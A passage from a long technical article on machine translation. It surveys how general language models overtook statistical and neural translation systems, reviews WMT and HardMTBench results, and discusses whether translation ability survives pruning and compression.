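Scores on the new test were spread about twice as far apart. From Chinese into English, the gap between the best and worst systems grew from 7.9 points to 15.7, and in the other direction it grew from 8.4 to 14.4. This is mostly because the weaker systems' scores fell further. Into English, Microsoft Translator fell from 89.4 to 77.8, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 94.9 to 91.4. The nine best scores into English are within 1.2 points, almost as close together as the nine best on FLORES-200. The new test separates the leaders better into Chinese, where the nine best scores are spread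 over 2.6 points instead of 0.8.

### Is it knowledge that makes these texts hard?

The hardness formula gives knowledge twice the weight of terminology, but that doesn't mean a lack of knowledge causes the errors. The table compares six of the domains. "Terms matched" is the share of technical terms for which the system used the expected translation.

| Domain | Knowledge score (D) | Translation quality | Terms matched |
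|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 83.9 | 87.7 | 66.1% |
| Healthcare | 77.4 | 90.6 | 61.4% |
| History | 76.1 | 75.7 | 44.8% |
| Finance | 74.8 | 92.0 | 58.5% |
| Education | 53.8 | 90.3 | 49.5% |
| Film and other media | 52.7 | 82.8 | 54.6% |

Finance and history have almost the same knowledge score, yet finance has the best translations of all 12 domains and history the worst. Across all 12, there is almost no correlation between the knowledge score and translation quality (about 0.03). One explanation is that the systems already have most of the knowledge the financial texts require. Gemini rated how much knowledge a text involves, and a text can involve a lot of knowledge without being hard for a system that has it.

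Terminology doesn't explain the pattern either. Translations of texts about education score well although they use only half the expected terms. The measure also counts acceptable synonyms as misses, such as "myocardial infarction" when the expected term is "heart attack", so the share of acceptable terms must be higher than these figures.

Historical texts probably combine several difficulties. Li and colleagues mention the language of old documents, personal names, official titles and culturally loaded words. The title *shangshu*, for example, meant something like a palace secretary under the Han dynasty and the head of a ministry under the Ming, so a translator needs world knowledge about which period the text covers and how its government worked. A system that struggles with Classical Chinese grammar, however, lacks knowledge of the language, and more facts about the Ming wouldn't help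 it.

Human checks could have helped to separate these. Li and colleagues had bilingual annotators examine 600 of the pairs and asked them, among other things, whether each pair requires specialised knowledge. They report that 96% of the domain labels and 95% of the reference translations were satisfactory, but give no figure for the question about specialised knowledge. Another complication is that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated the texts for difficulty, was one of the 22 systems tested.

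A better way to find out would be to test whole passages as Conia and colleagues tested names, with and without the right database entry. A tester could have a system translate a passage from HardMTBench, then translate it again with an encyclopedia entry on the subject. If adding the entry corrects the translation of *shangshu*, the system lacked a fact, or at least needed a reminder of it. If the sentence is still wrong, the problem is more likely to be grammar or style.

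## How did general language models take over translation?

Whether a system can translate *shangshu* depends heavily on the texts it learned from. Statistical systems and the first neural ones learned mostly from existing translations, while a large language model can learn from almost any writing. General models took over once researchers had a kind of network that could learn from so much text and found that it also learned to translate in the process.

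### Counting phrases

By the mid-2000s the usual method was phrase-based statistical translation. Developers started with millions of sentence pairs, many of them from parliaments and international bodies that publish in several languages. A program worked out which words corresponded in each pair, then listed short phrases with their counterparts. The estimate for a phrase pair is a ratio of counts:

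P(target phrase | source phrase) = times the two correspond ÷ times the source phrase occurs

In an example with invented numbers, a system must translate "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen". If "pen" occurs 1,000 times in the English texts and corresponds to *Stift* (a writing pen) 920 times and to *Laufstall* (a playpen) 30 times, the estimated probabilities are 0.92 and 0.03. Using only these estimates, the system would write *Stift* every time.

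But the system also had counts of how often each short run of words appeared in ordinary German text, and it multiplied the two kinds of estimate. Germans presumably write about things *im Laufstall* more often than about things *im Stift*. If the run with *Laufstall* is 50 times as common, the playpen scores 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 and the writing pen 0.92 × 1 = 0.92, so the system chooses the playpen. A statistical system could therefore pick up bits of world knowledge that nobody had entered as facts.

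These scraps of text gave the system little context. It typically counted runs of at most five words, which are too short to connect "pen" with "ink" in "The ink he had bought the day before was in the pen". Because this sentence also ends in "was in the pen", the system would translate "pen" as a playpen, as it correctly did for the box. The counts for one word also did not help it translate similar words. The program treated *Kiste* and *Schachtel*, two German words for a box, as unrelated symbols and had to learn about each separately.

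### Predicting the next word of a translation

Neural translation replaced the tables of counts with a single network that represents each word as a long list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists, so what the network learns about *Kiste* partly applies to *Schachtel* as well. The network gives a probability to every word that could come next in the translation. Training adjusts its parameters to make this sum as large as possible over all the sentence pairs:

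Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the source text, yₜ is word t of the human translation, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the words before it. The sum is the logarithm of the product that ContraPro uses to compare German pronouns. If the human translator wrote *Laufstall* and the network gave that word a probability of 0.1, training changes the parameters slightly so that *Laufstall* would get a higher probability next time and other words a lower one. To translate a new text, the system picks a likely first word, adds it to the translation, and repeats this for each next word until it predicts the end of the text.

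The formula has no term for factual knowledge, but such knowledge can help to maximise it. A network that has learned roughly how big things are will predict *Laufstall* and *Stift* better than one that has not. But such a network learns about inkstands only if somebody has translated texts that mention them, and most writing is never translated. Developers partly solved this with back-translation, in which a machine translates ordinary German text into English to create artificial sentence pairs. That let the system learn from more German, but each text still had to go through a translation system first.

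### Attention and the Transformer

Early neural systems squeezed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length before writing any of the translation, and they tended to lose the details of long sentences. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio proposed attention, which lets the system consult every source word again at each step. The network gives each source word a score for its relevance to the word it is about to write, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

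weight of a word = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all words

It then averages the words' representations using these weights. If the system is about to translate "pen" in the sentence about the ink, and "ink" has a score of 2 while the other eleven words score 0, "ink" gets 7.39 ÷ 18.39, or about 40% of the weight, and each of the others gets about 5%. The ten-word distance to "ink", which made the phrase counts fail, makes no difference here.

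Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier networks read a text one word at a time. A Transformer relates each word in the source directly to all the others, and it produces each word of the translation using the source and the words it has already produced. Vaswani and colleagues designed it for translation and tested it mainly on that. After training on about 4.5 million sentence pairs, it scored 28.4 BLEU from English into German, over two points better than any earlier system.

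The Transformer's faster training probably mattered more in the long run than its improvement in BLEU. A Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, so developers could train it on far more text than they could use with earlier networks. There were not enough translated documents in the world to make full use of this capacity.

### Dropping the source text

A translation Transformer has one part that reads the source and another that writes the target. In 2018 OpenAI built its first GPT model from the writing part alone and trained it on ordinary English books. The quantity to maximise becomes:

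Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the translation formula without x, the source text, so any document can serve as training material. The model can still translate, because the source can be part of the preceding text. If a document reads "English: The inkstand was in the pen. German:", the most natural continuation is a German version of the sentence. A model that predicts text well enough should produce one, provided it has learned what German looks like and what tends to follow a label like "German:".

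OpenAI's next model, GPT-2, gave an early sign in 2019 that this could work. Its developers had tried to remove web pages in other languages from its training data, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French, including passages in which English-speaking writers quoted a French phrase and then explained it. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 BLEU translating French into English, which is a poor result, but nobody had trained it to translate.

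In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster systematically searched for such passages in the training data of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They used the term "incidental bilingualism" for what a model learns from bilingual text that nobody included to teach it translation. About 1.4% of the training examples contained more than one language, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence along with its translation. The training data was so large that these translations came to more than 30 million sentence pairs, in at least 44 languages.

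The 2017 Transformer was trained on about 36 million sentence pairs for English and French. PaLM's training text happened to contain about as many translated pairs as a dedicated system might have for one large language pair, but they were spread over many languages, and the languages with the most text also had the most translations. PaLM was trained only to predict text, but that text included translations.

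Mixed-language text that contains no translations may help too. A forum post that switches from English to Spanish halfway through a discussion of football shows which Spanish words go with that subject. Text in a single language probably also contributes. *Hund* in German and "dog" in English both appear near words for leashes, vets and barking, so a network can be more efficient by representing them similarly. A few translations are then enough to link much of the two vocabularies.

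Briakou and colleagues tested how much the bilingual text mattered by training smaller models with and without it. Removing it made translation substantially worse, though less so in the larger of these models. That fits the idea that a bigger network can link languages with fewer explicit translations. But nobody trained a model of PaLM's full size without bilingual text, so the experiment doesn't show that one could do without it.

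### Facts that nobody entered

Predicting text supplies world knowledge in much the same way. An Italian review might call *Il giovane Holden* a novel by J. D. Salinger, and an English encyclopedia might describe Holden Caulfield as the narrator of Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. A model that has learned to predict the names in both texts has the information it needs to connect the two titles, even if they never appeared together in its training text and no bilingual dictionary includes the book.

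Facts about size and shape are scattered more thinly through text. Few people have written that an inkstand does not fit inside a writing pen, but many stories have people dipping pens into inkstands or lifting toddlers out of pens, and a network predicts such stories better if it represents what the objects are like. Facts and grammar both improve prediction, so a language model learns both through the same training procedure, without the hand-written entries that slowed PANGLOSS down.

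This answers Bar-Hillel's worry about who would write the encyclopedia, though the result is less dependable than an encyclopedia. A fact that helps with one word in a billion has little influence on training, so a model may learn it weakly or not at all. GPT-4o scored 47% on difficult names without access to a database, as one would expect if it learns facts this way. A model also learns errors that people repeat often enough.

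### From predicting text to translating on request

A model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use as a translator. Given a request to translate a letter, it may write a second request instead, because the web contains lists of requests. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and suitable replies, and many also train it specifically on translation.

*North Small Translate*, Cohere's report on its 218-billion-parameter translation model, describes this further training in five steps. The table shows the model's average score across 14 languages after each step. An LLM judge scored its translations of the WMT25 texts.

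| Training step | Score |
|---|---|
| General instructions, and more languages | 71.3 |
| Selected translations and related tasks | 76.2 |
| Choosing the better of two translations | 80.1 |
| Practice with an LLM judge's score as the reward | 80.0 |
| A short second round of choosing | 81.8 |

For the choosing step, Cohere had the model translate a document. A second model marked the mistakes in the draft and a third corrected them, for up to ten rounds. Training then raised the probability of the corrected version relative to the draft. Because the model wrote the drafts, the examples concentrated on mistakes it makes. The reward step made translations more accurate in meaning, but worse in a few languages with little training data, where the judge was also weak. The last step was meant to repair this.

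Cohere used human translations only in the first step and machine translations in the rest. This would have made little sense for a statistical system, which worked by counting what human translators had done. Much of the ability was present before any of the specialised steps. Command A+, the company's general model built on the same foundation, scores 76.5 on the WMT26 texts, while the translation model scores 83.6.

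### WMT from 2023 to 2025

WMT's yearly rankings show how quickly the change came. For each language pair, the organisers report a top group of systems, or "winning cluster". They order the systems by average human score and draw a line wherever every system above is significantly better than every system below in a statistical test. The systems above the first line are the top group.

A system can be in the top group even if it scored significantly below the leader. Suppose three systems score 90, 88 and 86, and only the first and third differ significantly. The second is too close to both for a line to separate it from either, so all three share the top group. A human translation's placement below the group is more informative, because it means assessors rated every system in the group significantly higher.

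In 2023 the organisers included GPT-4, prompted with five sample translations, and it was already among the stronger systems for many language pairs. That year assessors rated the human reference translation for Chinese into English below most of the machine translations. This probably reflects a poor reference more than outstanding machines, but it meant that evaluators could no longer assume a professional translation was the upper limit on quality.

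At WMT24, Kocmi and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, won in 9 of 11 language pairs. Unbabel's Tower-70B, a translation model derived from a general one, won in 8 (ties allow more than one winner). The human reference was in the top group for 7 pairs.

The WMT25 evaluation covered 60 systems. Research groups submitted 36, most of which used language models, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led in 14 language pairs, according to Kocmi and colleagues, and the human reference was in the top group for only 6 of 15. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), a summary by one of the organisers, reports that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, which Dranch describes as neural machine translation engines, scored below the language models on every task.

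The WMT25 results also showed that automatic rankings can be misleading without human assessment. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first automatically for every language pair but one, yet people rated it considerably lower than the best systems. It was still the strongest entry in the category for smaller open models.

Nine human references fell outside the top group, but this does not show that machines translate better than people in those nine languages. Each reference is the work of particular translators under particular conditions, and the assessors miss errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled professional translators recheck English-to-Russian translations from WMT24. WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that these translators found. Two automatic error detectors caught 33% and 44%, so they also missed more than half.

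### WMT26

The organisers presented the latest results in Budapest in November 2026, in a findings paper by Kocmi and colleagues subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Assessors now compare translations side by side, and the organisers planned to have them judge nearly every entry instead of using automatic scores to remove the weaker ones.

*In the Blind* recalculates the human scores for 16 of the language pairs and identifies six systems as the strongest: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT. Their averages on the same passages are within about three points of each other. Gemini and GPT-5.5 are general models, and UvA-MT prompts language models. Titles in the conference programme, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, describe TRIVE as a "translation agent" and Wayfinder as an "agentic ensemble", meaning that it combines the work of several models.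 *Lumen* is a dedicated translation model with 14.8 billion parameters, built on the architecture of the general model Qwen3-14B. None of the six is the older kind of neural system that learns only from sentence pairs.

Human translation from scratch ranked first overall. Human post-editing ranked second if every document counts equally, but eighth if every passage does, because a software document contributes many more passages than a speech. The ranking is not quite a fair comparison, since assessors scored different passages for different systems and human translations exist for only six of the language pairs.

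The *In the Blind* team's entry can serve as a baseline for comparing human translators with machine systems. On shared passages, human translation from scratch scored 5.7 points higher than the entry, and post-editing scored 5.8 points higher. In the same six language pairs, the six strongest systems scored about 5.3 points higher on average. By this rough measure, assessors rated the best systems and the human translators about equally. Speech, with its faulty transcripts, is an exception for many systems.

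The scores also help explain why the LLM judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* preferred post-edited translations to ones written from scratch. If people rate the two about equally, the judge is probably penalizing choices that human readers don't object to.

The *In the Blind* entry shows how inaccurate automatic measures can be. The team generated translations with seven models, and a program selected one per document, mainly by an automatic measure called MetricX. Assessors rated the entry within about two points of the six leaders where the program chose a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points behind them where it chose one by any of the five open models. The leaders did no worse on those documents, so the texts were not harder. Google's TranslateGemma, a dedicated translation model, had the best average MetricX score, but assessors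 scored its selected documents at 54 on average, compared with 79 for those by GPT-5.5.

The two dedicated translation models in that group, TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5, received each text in their own fixed formats, which may have left out the special instructions that came with it. Under WMT's (2026) rules, failing to follow an instruction counts as a translation error. Some of the gap could therefore reflect missing instructions rather than worse translation.

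### When the services changed

Google Translate began in 2006 with statistical translation. In September 2016 Google announced that it was switching to a neural system, starting with Chinese into English. In the company's own tests on simple, isolated sentences, the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than the older, phrase-based statistical one.

Google brought language models into Google Translate more gradually. In June 2024 it said that PaLM 2, the successor to the model that Briakou and colleagues studied, had helped it add 110 languages, partly because the model could learn closely related languages efficiently. In December 2025 it announced that Gemini would improve the translation of idioms, slang and local expressions, at first for users in the United States and India and between English and nearly 20 other languages. Because the change was gradual, a score for Google Translate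 may depend on the month and the language pair tested.

DeepL, which launched in 2017 as a neural translation service, announced its own language model in July 2024. The company said the model was specialised for translation and that language experts in its blind tests preferred the output 1.3 times as often as Google Translate's and 1.7 times as often as that of ChatGPT with GPT-4. Yandex has also adapted a language model for translation, at least in research. The title of its WMT26 paper describes the work as being done "at 235B", presumably 235 billion parameters.

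Cohere's comparison shows that these services still differ a good deal. The WMT26 scores come from an LLM judge. WMT24++ is an older set of texts, which Cohere scored with the automatic measure xCOMET. The terminology test supplies a glossary with the request, and the structured test checks whether the system can translate text in formats such as web pages without breaking the formatting.

| System | WMT26 | WMT24++ | Terminology | Structured text | Long context |
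|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 | 89.7 | 93.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81.6 | 78.3 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 20.0 |
| DeepL NextGen | 81.4 | 81.8 | 47.8 | 64.5 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5 | 79.2 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 19.4 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 | 38.1 | 48.8 | 21.3 |

On WMT24++, DeepL comes first and Google Translate is slightly ahead of Cohere's own model. On WMT26, Google Translate is 15 points behind Cohere's model. The two columns use different measures, and an LLM judge may be picking up errors that xCOMET misses. But the terminology scores suggest that the gap also comes from how the systems handle instructions. General models can use almost any instruction in the request, while DeepL and Google Translate do badly when the test depends on one.

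Part of the takeover came from a change in what people ask a translation system to do. Language models can handle a client's request for a formal letter, a fixed set of product names and an intact web page. The phrase-based system of 2006 had no way to accept such instructions. For someone who just wants the gist of a paragraph in English, the older services may have lost much less ground than the WMT rankings suggest.

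### Where dedicated systems hold on

DeepL's first place on long contexts in Cohere's comparison is one exception to the takeover. It scores 56.5, while most of the open general models score between 20 and 30. DeepL's system is now also a language model, so this is a success for specialisation, not for the older neural method. Cohere limited the comparison to systems with fewer than a trillion parameters, which excludes the largest general models.

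Tencent's translation team compares a wider range of systems in *Hy-MT3* (2026). The scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from two LLM judges. The first two columns use FLORES-200, the test of short, news-style sentences. The last covers translation between Mandarin and five languages or varieties of China, including Tibetan, Uyghur and Cantonese. Of the language models, only GPT-6.1-Sol ran in thinking mode.

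| System | English and 31 languages | English and 64 lower-resource languages | WMT26 | Mandarin and minority languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 89.5 | 92.1 |
| Hy-MT3-30B (dedicated) | 94.8 | 92.7 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 93.8 | 91.7 | 85.9 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.2 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 50.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| iFlytek Translator | 87.1 | 76.7 | 60.3 | 76.8 |

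Microsoft Translator is 6 points behind GPT-6.1-Sol on short sentences in the 31 languages, but 23 points behind on WMT26. A separate scoring method with a different judge gives smaller gaps of about 4 and 15 points. WMT26 has longer and messier texts as well as instructions, so the larger gap there fits the pattern in Cohere's results.

In the last column, the commercial service from iFlytek, a Chinese company, does about as well as Kimi-K3.1-Pro and far better than Gemma 4 31B, although both beat it easily on everything else. This is probably because iFlytek collected material in these languages and Gemma's developers collected little. But the general model GPT-6.1-Sol is still 15 points ahead of iFlytek, and Kimi rises to 90.9 in thinking mode.

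For languages with little written text, data seem to matter more than the type of system. Tencent's previous model of the same size covered 38 languages and scored 67.8 on English and the 64 lower-resource languages. The score rose to 92.7 after the team extended coverage to 102 languages, although the model was dedicated to translation both times.

A shortage of data can also make a model write in the wrong language. Before the *In the Blind* team added a check for this, its program selected translations in the wrong language for about 150 of 3,277 documents. Of 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Russian is spoken in the same region as Kazakh, though the languages are unrelated, and there is far more Russian text to learn from. The automatic measures did not penalize the wrong language, and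 often scored fluent Russian above the correct Kazakh alternative.

For the smallest languages, some researchers still supply translation systems with written rules or dictionaries. Flammie Pirinen's WMT26 entry for Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia, uses Apertium, a platform for rule-based translation. It creates the language pair by combining existing dictionaries and translating rules. Another team adds dictionaries to language models for Belarusian. For Ainu, an endangered language of Japan, Hara and colleagues supplement a general language model with a dedicated neural system and word lists. According to its title, a paper on Ligurian and Ladin, two minority languages of Italy, explores "the Limits of LLM Adaptation".

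These titles show where people expect general models to need help, but they don't show that the alternatives are better. Lumen also translates into Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin. But the incidental translations from which PaLM learned so much are scarce in languages with few books and websites. For these languages, a dictionary and a set of grammar rules may still contain more than a model can learn from the web.

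## Can the ability to translate be separated from general knowledge?

A general language model that translates weather forecasts can also write programs and answer questions about the Ming dynasty. A company that only wants translations still pays to store and run the whole model. Engineers have therefore tried to keep the ability to translate and drop the rest, either by training smaller specialized models or by cutting large models down.

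Developers have built many models that translate well and do little else. They usually test only the translations, so it is much harder to find out whether any of these models also knows little about the world. A model that can't hold a conversation about the Ming dynasty may still know what a *shangshu* was and translate the title correctly.

### A small specialist against larger general models

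Tencent's dedicated translation model Hy-MT3-30B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Its layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. *Hy-MT3* compares this model with much larger general models on HardMTBench, the collection of knowledge-intensive Chinese and English texts, and on 5,000 texts from real use, spread evenly over ten areas such as politics, medicine and sport. None of the models in the table used thinking mode.

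| Model | Texts from real use | Knowledge-intensive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3-1.8B | 84.45 | 76.44 |
| Hy-MT3-7B | 89.09 | 83.91 |
| Hy-MT3-30B | 91.30 | 88.93 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 90.23 | 92.04 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90.94 | 92.30 |

Hy-MT3-30B scores slightly higher than Qwen3.8-Max on texts from real use, but more than three points lower on knowledge-intensive texts. Tencent's team suggests that larger models can store more knowledge about the world and particular subjects.

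The three Tencent models' scores fit this explanation. From the smallest model to the largest, scores rise by 7 points on texts from real use and by 12 on knowledge-intensive texts. Hy-MT3-30B also scores 5 points higher than Hy-MT3-7B on the knowledge-intensive texts. It uses fewer than half as many parameters for each token but stores about four times as many, so the number of stored parameters seems to matter more here than the amount of computation.

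Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Tencent's previous model also had 30 billion parameters and scored only 81.38 on HardMTBench, so better training added more than 7 points without an increase in size. HardMTBench texts are also difficult for reasons other than the knowledge they require.

The scores themselves call for caution. Tencent ran the tests, and each score is the average from two LLM judges. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is also a contestant, and the other is an older Qwen model. Among the models that used thinking mode, DeepSeek's model ranked second on HardMTBench with these judges but fifth with GEMBA, a scoring method for which Tencent used an OpenAI model as the judge. On knowledge-intensive texts, the gap between Qwen3.8-Max and Hy-MT3-30B shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.9 with GEMBA, so it is probably real but smaller than it looks. The texts from real use have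 no GEMBA score, and it seems best to treat a lead of 0.36 points there as a tie.

### More thinking and more drafts

General models translate better when they write out reasoning first. In Tencent's tests, thinking mode raises Kimi-K3.1-Pro's average on general translation from 86.01 to 92.13. More than half of that gain comes from translation between Mandarin and China's minority languages. When scored with GEMBA, the overall gain is much smaller, from 81.47 to 82.77, and there is no improvement on those languages, so it is uncertain how much thinking mode helps there.

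The approximate cost of a translation is easier to work out:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × tokens written

A model that uses 3 billion parameters per token needs about 600 billion operations to write a translation of 100 tokens. If it first wrote 1,500 tokens of reasoning, it would need 16 times as many. According to *Hy-MT3*, a translation typically takes from a few times to more than ten times as much computation in thinking mode. Even without thinking mode, Qwen3.8-Max needs over 30 times as much computation as Hy-MT3-30B.

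As with idioms, thinking may help a model use knowledge it already has. On HardMTBench, it raises the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller relative of Qwen3.8-Max, from 84.54 to 89.24. That is slightly above Hy-MT3-30B but three points below Qwen3.8-Max without thinking mode. The much smaller Gemma4-E4B gains less than a point. Reasoning seems to make up for some of what a smaller model lacks, if the model isn't too small.

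Repeated drafting is another way to use more computation on a translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes a system in which two general models each translate a text eight times. For each new draft, the model is asked to improve the previous one. An LLM judge then compares the drafts in pairs, and the draft with the best win-loss record becomes the translation. The judge sees each pair in both orders, since LLM judges often change their verdict when the order changes. The process takes 16 drafts and 142 comparisons for every text.

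The judge's choices are better than chance but far from reliable. In a trial with eight translations of each text, it picked the one that people had rated highest 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Cohere's translation model has an optional mode that adds steps after the first translation. According to *North Small Translate*, this mode raises the model's WMT26 score by only 0.8 points and slightly lowers its score for following a glossary.

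A model can improve its translation without learning anything new, so a poor first draft doesn't prove that it lacked the knowledge. This makes it harder to use translation scores to measure what a model knows.

### What training for translation does to other abilities

Training a general model to translate can badly damage its other abilities, but it doesn't have to. *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compared several translation models with general ones. In the table, "Translation" is an automatic score for seven languages with plenty of training data. "General requests" is how often an LLM judge preferred the model's answer to that of Qwen 2.5 72B, a general model. The last column is the percentage of instructions the model followed in a test where a program could check the result.

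| Model | Translation | General requests | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (general) | 81.9 | 13.4% | 66.9% |
| GemmaX 9B (translation) | 84.3 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Tower-v2 70B (translation) | 86.4 | 4.0% | 51.2% |
| Tower+ 9B (both) | 86.3 | 33.5% | 83.8% |
| Tower+ 72B (both) | 86.7 | 54.5% | 89.0% |

Tower-v2 translates these seven languages about as well as Tower+ 72B, yet it almost never wins on general requests. So a model can translate very well without being generally helpful.

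The table doesn't show that Tower-v2 or GemmaX lost any factual knowledge, because a model that responds badly to questions will lose these comparisons even if its knowledge is intact. In a test that combined translation with other instructions, such as changing the format of dates, Rei and colleagues had to remove those instructions before GemmaX and another translation model would translate at all. That looks more like a failure to handle unfamiliar requests than a loss of knowledge.

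The Tower+ models avoided most of this damage because their training was more varied. Translation tasks made up only about 22% of the 1.3 million examples in the main stage of fine-tuning, and the rest included mathematics, programming and ordinary questions. An earlier stage, which used 32 billion tokens of mostly monolingual text and translations, raised Tower+ 9B's translation score by 3.3 points across all its languages but by only 0.8 in the seven with the most data. It also made the model worse at general requests. The translation gains were apparently largest in the languages where the original model was weakest.

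General ability and multilingual skill also vary separately across models. Rei and colleagues gave the same translation training to Gemma 2 9B and the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. The Qwen model was better at general requests, but the Gemma model was better at translation, especially in languages with less data. Qwen 2.5 had weaker multilingual skills before the training, and its greater general ability did not make up for them.

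### Making a model smaller

Engineers can also shrink a trained model. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16. Pruning removes parts of the network, from individual connections to whole layers.

*Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues) reports how well thirteen teams did this for translation. Most started with the general model Gemma 3 12B. The table shows several results, with quality scored by COMET-Kiwi, a program that needs no reference translation.

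| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Size (GiB) | Czech to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22.7 | 56.3 | 77.0 |
| 4-bit, no image component, smaller vocabulary | 6.0 | 54.9 | 75.7 |
| 4 of 48 layers removed, retrained, 4-bit | 6.6 | 55.7 | 75.8 |
| 25% of feed-forward parts removed, 4-bit | 5.7 | 53.7 | 72.5 |
| 50% of feed-forward parts removed, 4-bit | 4.3 | 26.5 | 55.6 |

Teams could remove the part of Gemma that processes images, and the vocabulary for scripts that the task didn't use, without reducing translation quality. In that sense, some of a general model can be separated from translation. They could also reduce the precision of the remaining parameters to 4 bits with little loss of quality. But quality collapsed when they removed half of the feed-forward parts, the blocks in each layer that process one token at a time.

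A high COMET-Kiwi score doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its facts, because a few wrong names or idioms barely lower the score. In one odd result, the model with a quarter of its feed-forward parts pruned scored 70.7 from English into Egyptian Arabic, while the complete model scored 61.5. The pruned model was slightly worse on a second automatic measure.

Tencent's tests of its own compressed models give a better idea of what is lost first, because they cover several kinds of text. Reducing Hy-MT3-30B to roughly 2 bits per parameter lowered its score by 0.5 points on texts from real use, 1.2 on HardMTBench, 2.1 on languages with little training data, and 2.5 on translation between Mandarin and the minority languages. The 7B model's losses follow the same order. Compression therefore harms knowledge-intensive translation somewhat more than ordinary translation, but it does the most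 harm to translation involving less common languages.

### Removing half of the experts

Mixture-of-experts models are convenient for this kind of research because an engineer can delete whole experts. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B translate sample texts and recorded how heavily the router used each expert. They then deleted the least-used experts, but kept more in the first and last layers, where models do most of their language-specific processing.

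The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1 and are averaged over five languages, translated both into and out of English. WMT24++ has more varied texts than FLORES. The last two rows show dedicated translation models for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | FLORES | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, complete | 20.9 billion | 0.942 | 0.830 |
| 50% of experts removed | 11.3 billion | 0.930 | 0.812 |
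| 69% removed | 7.8 billion | 0.859 | 0.734 |
| 75% removed, retrained | 6.6 billion | 0.902 | 0.789 |
| 87.5% removed, retrained | 4.2 billion | 0.871 | 0.747 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 4.3 billion | 0.945 | 0.852 |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 billion | 0.918 | 0.784 |

The model's translations barely got worse when Martin and colleagues removed half of its experts. When they instead removed the experts that the router relied on most, performance collapsed much earlier, so those experts matter for translation. They chose which experts to remove using German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, but the pruned model also performed well in Russian, Spanish and Mandarin. Its performance declined at about the same rate on specialised material, such as technical texts in Bengali, as on the FLORES benchmark.

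When the researchers removed too many of the model's experts, it often repeated itself, broke the required format or never reached a final answer, though the translations it did finish could still score well. With 87.5% of the experts removed, every output failed until the researchers retrained the pruned model on translations from the complete one.

Martin and colleagues list factual knowledge among the abilities that aren't directly relevant to translation, but they tested only translation. The remaining half may contain most of the facts that translators need. The deleted half may also have contained facts that matter in too few sentences to change the average.

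Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, got a very different result when they used ordinary English text to choose the experts. They removed a quarter of the experts from four models and asked the same questions about short passages in English and in Lithuanian. The models typically lost 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One version of Qwen3-30B still answered 93% of the English questions correctly, but its score in Lithuanian fell from 90% to 22%, which is no better than guessing. Translation into Lithuanian also got much worse than translation into English did. The pruned models switched to English, invented word forms or failed to stop.

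Using Lithuanian text to choose which experts to keep prevented most of this damage and didn't make English comprehension worse. Yet 90–94% of the experts kept were the same whether the text was Lithuanian or English. In the last layers, eight experts handled more than half of the models' processing of Lithuanian, and pruning based on English removed some of them. So a model can lose a language and still answer the same questions in English almost as well as before.

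Moslem, Al Farouq and Kelleher (2025), in *Iterative Layer Pruning for Efficient Translation Inference*, instead removed whole layers from a general model, starting with the least important, and retrained the rest. This preserved the model's translation quality from Czech into German and from English into Egyptian Arabic. Martin and colleagues found Egyptian Arabic harder to restore by retraining than German or Spanish, so their method may again have worked better for the languages with the most data.

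### Do facts disappear before translation does?

None of these experiments tests factual knowledge and translation in the same pruned model. Studies of factual knowledge alone suggest that pruning harms it quite early, though the evidence conflicts.

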